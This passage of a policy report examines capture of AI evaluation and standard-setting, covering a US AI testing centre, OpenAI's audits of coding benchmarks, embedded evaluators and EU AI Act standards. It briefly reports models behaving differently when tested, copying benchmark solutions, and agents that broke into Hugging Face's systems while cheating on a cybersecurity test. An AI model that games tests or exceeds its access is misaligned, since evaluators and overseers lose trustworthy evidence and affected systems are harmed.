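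Suppressing results is much harder to justify than setting a laboratory's priorities. A laboratory told to study hacking before bias can still produce findings that embarrass ministers, but if ministers decide which findings anyone sees, its work is only as trustworthy as they are. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but it hardly requires withholding every assessment. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) proposes giving the public unclassified ratings and the developer confidential findings, and classifying only the details of dangerous capabilities. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, wrote it with a colleague. The June halt was also supposed to last only while the government carried out the executive order, and that excuse had become unconvincing by November.

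The director's removal is more ambiguous. He had recently worked for Anthropic, so he had a conflict of interest in testing its models. But the government knew this when it hired him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about his old employer. The claim that the feud caused his removal comes from anonymous officials, so it justifies suspicion but little more.

Moving staff to the White House is less serious than suppressing a result, but it makes suppression easier. The administration says poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary, and supporters think it could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. If that happened, the industry would have captured its tester through political control.

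Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an evaluator could become a subsidiary of the intelligence community, but that one with no access to intelligence could miss a dangerous capability until an adversary found it. They would let a small group with security clearances share what it knows about threats to improve the tests, without letting the government write the tests. NIST's reviewers wanted much the same relationship between NIST and the NSA.

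The restrictions on models are the hardest to judge. If CAISSI found that two models each completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the government restricted only the one whose developer had quarrelled with the president, there might be a good reason, such as weaker safeguards, but officials should be able to state it. The treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against the theory that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request for changes while Anthropic got a legal ban, and outsiders can't tell whether the models' test results justified the difference.

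It would help if the government published criteria before testing, and if there were a record of who asked for each change to a report. Around the start of November, the administration instead declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

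CAISSI's weak legal footing is also a problem. Carpenter suggests measuring a regulator against the statutes Congress has passed, but Lutnick could redefine this body's purpose in a press release. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. A purpose fixed in statute would give critics something to measure the centre against, and officials would need Congress to change it.

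Congress may also see the evidence. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. From January, their committees can subpoena the unpublished assessments and the messages between CAISSI and the White House, although the president may claim executive privilege over some of them. Those documents are the most likely to show whether officials withheld results because they were dangerous or because they were inconvenient.

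## Is AI evaluation easier to capture than older kinds of standard?

Developers, like the White House, can limit what CAISI learns, because the centre depends on them to share their unreleased models voluntarily. Older testers rarely needed such permission. An insurer that doubted a boiler cutoff could buy one and test it, and Christie and Schultz exposed the Nasdaq dealers by studying their quoted prices.

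AI evaluation differs from those cases in several ways. A handful of developers hold the most capable models, the computing power needed to study them and much of the expertise. They decide what outside testers can see, and often what the testers can publish. Experts still disagree about how to measure many of the things that matter, and models change faster than a committee can write a standard. These conditions give developers an advantage, but there is still fairly little research on how they use it.

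### How companies influence AI policy

The best early study is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts were American, and none worked at a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

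| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and public hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials learn and withholding the rest | 9 |
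| Status | Using the prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |

Agenda-setting matters most for evaluation because it includes choosing what to measure. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, though it covers very little of the harm. Academic capture also matters, since universities often can't afford to run large models. A think-tank leader said this produces research that suits whoever owns the computers.

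These numbers show how often experts raised a channel, which is a weak guide to how well it works. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, and capture is hard to prove when experts disagree this much about what regulation is for.

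*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms. Seven experts discussed news reports weekly for ten months, and the team drafted the list from their notes and earlier research. Two annotators then applied the list to each of 100 news articles, and the team revised it as they went. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The annotators found 249 instances of the mechanisms, which range from lobbying to consortia that set standards without the other affected groups.

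The method is better suited to listing mechanisms than to measuring them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, so its apparent frequency depends heavily on who picked the articles. The annotators also disagreed a lot at first, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, before settling their differences through discussion. Hyping a product or breaking a privacy law counts as an instance whether or not any policy changed, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim, but they still urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, which their article counts alone don't support.

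In comments of equal length on US federal AI policy, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) report this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which covers 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The pattern is roughly the opposite of what might be expected if information is the companies' main advantage, since they would then have reason to flood regulators with it.

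Tran and colleagues also checked which commenters cited their own work. About half of the business comments did so at least once, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Only 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence should therefore look at particular organisations, including some that campaign against the industry.

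Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capturing regulators through information. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out capture by frontier developers. The business group includes every kind of company that commented, and the researchers could not measure whether a citation changed any rule. They also counted only submitted evidence. If a developer finds that its model can help someone attack a power grid and tells nobody, the finding will not appear in any count of citations. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this kind of withholding. One of their examples was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

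### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

A developer can also influence the measure itself. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of real programming problems. A model receives a bug report from a public software project and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests.

Some of those tests were faulty, so OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and in August 2024 released a cleaner set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* connects this work to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The rest of the industry soon adopted the set as a standard measure of coding ability.

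OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) criticizes the company's own test. It reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name. OpenAI also found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems and solutions, which they had probably seen in training.

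The flawed problems make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If the rest were sound, a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Small differences between the top models were therefore weak evidence of which was better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. After OpenAI's AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken.

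Some of the faults made models look worse than they were, but others must have made them look better. The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. OpenAI's agents did not count 531 of the tasks as broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 that they did count as broken. It could have passed these because the hidden tests were too lax or because it already knew the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

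OpenAI designed, ran and published the Pro audit without an independent check. The nearest comparison is from a contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, who reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This supports OpenAI's view that the test had serious problems but doesn't confirm the 30% figure.

The audit may well be correct, since OpenAI explained its method in some detail and had to retract its own advice, which was slightly embarrassing. But OpenAI still has a conflict of interest. It sells coding models, and high scores help it sell them. It also uses test results to decide what safeguards its models need, so low scores on a test of dangerous abilities could spare it expensive precautions.

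An honest audit doesn't remove this conflict, because the company also decides which tests to audit and which results to publish. Suppose a developer audits five tests and finds that three make its models look too weak and two make them look too strong. If it publishes only the first three audits, it will mislead the public even though every number it releases is accurate. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but its February audit was selective in a milder way, because it examined only problems that a model had often failed. That is a sensible way to find tests that reject good answers, but it would miss most tests that accept bad ones.

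### Leaving new questions to faster bodies

A formal standards committee would have struggled to keep up with these tests. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, report that the shortest ISO timetable for a standard is 18 months. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a committee had begun an 18-month standard based on the test at the start of that period, it would still have had ten months of work left when the test was close to losing its main supporter.

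Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. The experts generally thought formal bodies such as ISO had good reputations and careful procedures, but they were less confident that these bodies could settle questions of value. One pointed out that it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to use a standard based on an American rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below four fifths of the most favoured group's.

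Interviewees also described familiar inequalities. One compared people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some companies place staff on several national committees, which can help them influence several votes because each country has one vote at ISO. But OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. They had little experience of formal standards and preferred to work through faster organisations, so the companies with the most influence at ISO are not always the ones that build the most capable models.

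Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies keep to "trailing-edge" issues, where experts already broadly agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. For "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new ability, they would rely on more agile partners, which could include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test each new model for bias by a recognised method, while MLCommons supplied the method and updated it every few months.

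This would deal with the delay fairly well and stop ISO from keeping a bad test in place for years. But the faster partner would write the details, which hold much of the power. The consortium might decide, for example, how large a gap between age groups a hiring test allows. The experts told Roberts and Ziosi that such organisations work more closely with AI companies than the formal bodies do. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's existing fast-track procedures risk corporate capture because they involve less scrutiny, and a consortium with few outside members would carry the same risk. A government institute has more distance from the companies, but CAISI shows how easily politicians can control one.

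Adding more outsiders to the faster bodies would help but slow them somewhat. Several of the experts said newcomers to standards committees had reopened nearly settled questions, partly because they couldn't attend every meeting. The consortium would probably face a similar choice between moving quickly and hearing from more people.

### The promise to let evaluators inside

For new models, outside testing has also often come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testers until recently often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, argues that this isn't enough. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and many risks depend on how well the developer monitors it. A model may also recognise that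 it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo would gain from closer access because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but a recent incident supports its argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo points out that testing a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

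In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedding as giving outsiders employee-like access to model training, testing and deployment. An evaluator with that access could read internal records and question staff, which would remove much of the developer's information advantage. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and could decide what the public learned.

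The first dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

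Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports. It usually removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

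Companies have secrets to protect, and a report that explained how to copy a model would be dangerous as well as costly. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. If a developer monitors only half of its internal AI agents, it may not want rivals to know, but the public can't judge the risk without knowing. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is also troubling, because a new evaluator that hopes for more work has the strongest reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

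There is also no settled way to pay embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

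A company that picks and pays its evaluator has the same leverage over it that banks had over credit rating agencies, and the small number of AI developers could increase that leverage. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer can't easily replace that client, whereas the developer can hire another evaluator. A nonprofit with its own funding avoids the financial pressure but still needs the developer to give it access.

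Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, unless the company makes clear what they are free to discuss.

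On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may still widen. The company acted voluntarily, which is to its credit, but this also means that nobody can make it continue.

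### Whether competition protects the tests

AI evaluation may well be harder to capture than this suggests, because developers compete fiercely and each has a reason to expose a test that overstates a rival's abilities. OpenAI's February audit found that its competitors' models, as well as its own, had been exposed to test answers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also stressed that AI companies often want different policies.

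Once a developer releases a model, any outsider with an account can also test it, without a seat on a committee or the developer's approval. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. The steel companies needed to win only one vote to exclude plastic conduit, but a developer that wanted to hide a weakness in a popular model would have to influence many testers who don't need its goodwill. For released models and public tests, evaluation is probably harder to capture than many older standards were.

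This protection is much weaker when the developers want the same thing. Nasdaq's dealers were competitors too, yet they kept spreads wide for years. AI developers may all prefer lenient safety tests and private results, and if Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over evaluators' reports at the same time. Outsiders can't easily make up for this, because very few have access to unreleased models or internal records. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at a second developer while they are embedded at the first. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to notice if one company's safeguards were much worse than its rivals'.

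Having many evaluators can even make capture worse if the developer chooses among them. Ten evaluators who test a model on their own initiative are a strong check on its developer. But if they have to compete for a single invitation to work inside the company, each has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others.

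## Who writes the standards and the code behind the EU AI Act?

Nobody can make OpenAI keep its embedded evaluators. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives public officials more control, because the European Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the law. Companies still help write the details. Harmonised standards will spell out the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. A code of practice does a similar job for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

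### From a legal duty to a standard

The European Commission explained how a standard gains legal effect in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The route has six steps:

1. The Act states a duty in general terms. For example, the company behind a high-risk system must manage its risks and make it suitably accurate.
2. The Commission asks standards organisations to write the detail. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. The European Files lists its ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.
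3. Experts draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can send comments. The national standards bodies then hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard obeys the matching part of the Act.

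Member states and the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

A company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, but most will prefer the certainty of the presumption of conformity. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, points out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that providers of most high-risk systems can also assess themselves. A typical firm will therefore check its own product against the standard and declare that it complies. If the standard is too lenient, outsiders might not notice before the product goes on sale.

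### What "acceptable" risk leaves open

Article 9 of the Act deals with risk management. After a company has reduced the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for how much risk that allows. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised this kind of wording as ambiguous.

Suppose a company's applicant-ranking tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified people under 50 and 7% of those over 50. If 20,000 qualified people over 50 apply, it wrongly rejects 600 more of them than it would at the lower rate. JTC 21 could set a maximum gap of two percentage points, and the tool would fail. If JTC 21 instead only required the company to measure the gap, try to shrink it and record why it accepts the rest, the tool would pass as long as the paperwork was in order.

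JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to govern a company's process more than the outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

There is a decent case for leaving the number out. One limit would hardly suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power grid, and nobody elected the engineers on JTC 21 to decide how much unfairness Europeans should tolerate. But if the standard has no limit, the company sets its own and saves money by choosing a loose one. Although a regulator or court might eventually disagree with its choice, until then the presumption of conformity protects the company more than the applicants.

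### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added a few from other online sources, such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
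| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, and nearly a quarter worked for American companies. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a membership list. When the Ombudsman later asked about the committee, CEN and CENELEC described their confidentiality rules and their newsletters but gave no breakdown of members. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and put the true membership at more than 200.

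A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample count as independents, the corporate share falls to 38% and everyone else's rises to 62%. Some consultants are independent and others work for technology companies, but they don't have to say publicly who pays them.

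Neither count is very reliable. Company engineers and consultants probably advertise committee work more than civil servants do, since it helps them find jobs and clients, so a LinkedIn search may overstate their share. The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and people who cared about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it. The Commission couldn't check the result against its own records, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

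A headcount is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the subject and at most five write the standards.

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the time and money involved would keep many civil society groups out of this work. A participant from a nonprofit later said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents. Conditions have improved since then. JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and the EU pays part of some groups' costs. The European Commission reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

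Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Chairing the group is more useful than holding several ordinary seats, because a chair can influence which objections the group takes seriously. But small firms are still part of industry, and they may side with Microsoft against the consumer groups on the cost of compliance.

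### How one company can speak for several countries

Civil society groups have more influence in the working groups than in the votes. EU law gives a right to take part to four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but only the national standards bodies can vote. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" at home. According to the Council of the EU, JTC 21's participants come from more than 20 countries.

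As at ISO, a company can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch. If its employees persuade several of these committees to take the same position, the national delegations will seem to have reached it independently when they meet at JTC 21. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, and that "they all have the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC had also seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague in another.

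The few published mirror committee lists suggest that outsiders would struggle to stop this. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil society members among the 89 on the British committee. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch committee. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

These facts are weaker evidence than they may seem. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed. Six company employees on a committee of 50 still have to persuade the other members. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary in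 November 2024.

### The fight over an ISO standard

The first draft of a European AI standard often comes from outside Europe. CEN and CENELEC have agreed with ISO and the IEC to give priority to international standards that meet Europe's legal and market needs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. It identified editors for seven of those texts, and six of the editors worked for companies.

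Insiders said industry dominated the international AI committee far more than it dominated JTC 21. The European consumer and trade union groups had no automatic right to attend the international committee's meetings, and attending both committees would have roughly doubled their costs.

The dispute peaked over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage AI. A participant said large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard under the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing JTC 21's work on the same subject.

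The main problem was the meaning of "risk", which in ISO/IEC 42001 is risk to the organisation and in the Act is risk to people's health, safety and rights. The 600 applicants who lose a fair chance may be a small risk to the hiring company, since few will find out and sue. The same participant said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The European Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. Public oversight worked here because officials knew the law and the draft well enough to see the problem. For earlier laws, the Commission had often relied on outside consultants, including Ernst & Young, to assess draft standards. It decided to use its own staff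 for AI, which avoided a conflict of interest, since Ernst & Young also had people on JTC 21.

### Why the standards came late and the law had to wait

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that JTC 21 missed both deadlines. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

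The original deadline was not very realistic. It allowed 23 months, while ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, and the Act itself was unfinished for the first year. October 2026 was 41 months after the request, which is slow but not extraordinary for a first standard on a new subject.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to deliver the standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a new drafting group would finish the texts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that work had sped up significantly.

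When the national bodies skip the vote, people who comment late are at a disadvantage, because JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A disability group that first sees a draft at the enquiry may therefore find a serious flaw too late to have it fixed before the standard comes into use. Companies with staff in the working groups can object earlier.

The speed-up came too late to keep the Act on its original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone the duties on high-risk systems. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first. Parliament and the member states agreed a deal in May 2026. The duties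 on stand-alone systems, originally due in August 2026, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into products such as machinery begin on 2 August 2028. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* reports that businesses welcomed the change.

Waiting made sense because small companies need the standard to know what "acceptable" means, while a large company can pay lawyers to work it out. But people whom a hiring tool treats unfairly will have waited 16 months longer for the law's protection, and the delay didn't require anyone on JTC 21 to vote against that protection.

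The postponement also changed companies' incentives. While the August 2026 date looked firm, a late standard was bad for almost every company, because the duties would have applied without an easy way to meet them. Now that lawmakers have moved the date once, a company that does not want the duties can hope they will move it again if the standards are still late. The new dates are fixed, which reduces this incentive, but the August 2026 date was also fixed before lawmakers moved it.

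### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that create the same presumption of conformity. A company would therefore gain little from stalling JTC 21, because the Commission could take over the drafting.

The threat has not been very convincing so far. In February 2026, after both deadlines had passed, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

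The industry groups' *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* warned that a wider plan to use such specifications across EU product law would create a "parallel structure" and undermine the partnership between public authorities and business. These groups have an interest in keeping the work in bodies where they hold most of the seats, but they are right that officials would need engineers' help. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21, two of them less actively, and about a dozen reviewed its drafts in February 2025. A staff of that size can probably judge a standard on accuracy, but would struggle to write ten standards itself.

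To make the threat credible, the Commission could prepare a specification for one overdue subject, such as risk management, rather than for all ten, and say when it will adopt it if JTC 21 has not finished.

### How the code of practice came about

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before any standard could be ready. The Commission's AI Office therefore organised the drafting of a code of practice that companies could choose to sign. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions.

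The developers met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops from which, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, other participants were absent. The group later made this its main complaint in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report with the German campaign group LobbyControl. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes the two groups' finding that big technology companies had "structural advantages from early on".

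The chairs had a good reason to meet the developers: to write a rule on testing a model before release, they needed to know how companies test models now and what a stricter test would cost. A thousand participants can't discuss this as usefully as a dozen developers in one room. But the meetings did not have to be closed to everyone else. A few independent testers could have attended and said whether a claim about cost was plausible.

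The code changed in a direction that many companies would have liked. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code, published that July, names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It also asks them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

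This sequence fits the complaint of privileged access, but it doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change. The chairs may have decided that discrimination usually arises in a particular use, such as hiring, which the rules on high-risk systems already cover. But those rules won't apply until December 2027, so that argument is weaker now than it was in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the developers did not get everything they wanted, although a company that would rather have no code can also object to a lenient one.

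The code matters more now than when companies signed it, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines. The European Parliament's researchers note that the Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but that it carries no presumption of conformity, so a signatory can follow it and still be found in breach of the Act. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, so the code, which one participant called a "stop-gap", was still the most detailed guide to the law.

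The Commission could make the code more official by giving it "general validity" across the EU. In an inquiry that began in February 2026, the European Ombudswoman asked how the Commission will decide whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. Unequal access to the drafting was easier to excuse in a code that companies could decline to sign. The Commission ought to reopen the text to the people who were not in the workshops before giving it a higher status.

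### Capture or slow procedure?

The record of JTC 21 clearly shows slow procedure and unequal participation, but the evidence of capture is much weaker. The Act gives the committee's work the clear public purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that a standard departs from that purpose, but only one standard existed by October 2026. The large companies lost the best documented dispute, which was over ISO/IEC 42001.

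Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. In its February 2025 review, the European Commission found problems with the level of detail in the draft requirements. Vague drafts would suit a company that wanted to avoid obligations, but a large committee also tends to produce them when it needs consensus on a new subject and is short of time.

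Some participants suspect that large companies deliberately delayed the work so that the international standards would be adopted by default. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did set the work back by more than a year. But that dispute was about the quality management standard, which was the first one finished, so it doesn't explain well why the others are even later.

The case for capture is somewhat stronger for the code of practice. The separate meetings are documented, and the list of compulsory risks became shorter. Only the chairs and the companies know whether the meetings caused that change.

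JTC 21's minutes would help to settle the question, but outsiders can't read them. Corporate Europe Observatory makes one confidentiality rule sound broader than it is by quoting only a commitment not to reveal who other participants are. The full rule covers only the use of information from outside the official minutes. A separate rule keeps all working documents inside the committee, and one participant felt unable even to say who the members were.

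Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the European Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which require published minutes, declared interests and a balanced membership. The Commission refused, mainly arguing that releasing the papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests and that the expert groups' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI systems. EU courts have treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, but the Commission argued that this applies only after the standards are published in the Official Journal.

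A committee without AI companies would write poor standards, but CEN and CENELEC could disclose conflicts of interest without excluding anyone, by publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients. The commercial argument for confidentiality is also weaker for minutes than for draft standards. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and a record of who objected to a clause is hardly a substitute for the standard itself.

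European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that its efforts on inclusiveness were now clearer, but that access to agendas, minutes and membership lists remained unresolved (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't compel the Commission to agree, but if it agrees soon, the public will be able to see who argued for what while most of the standards are still drafts.

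## How does California choose who may verify AI systems?

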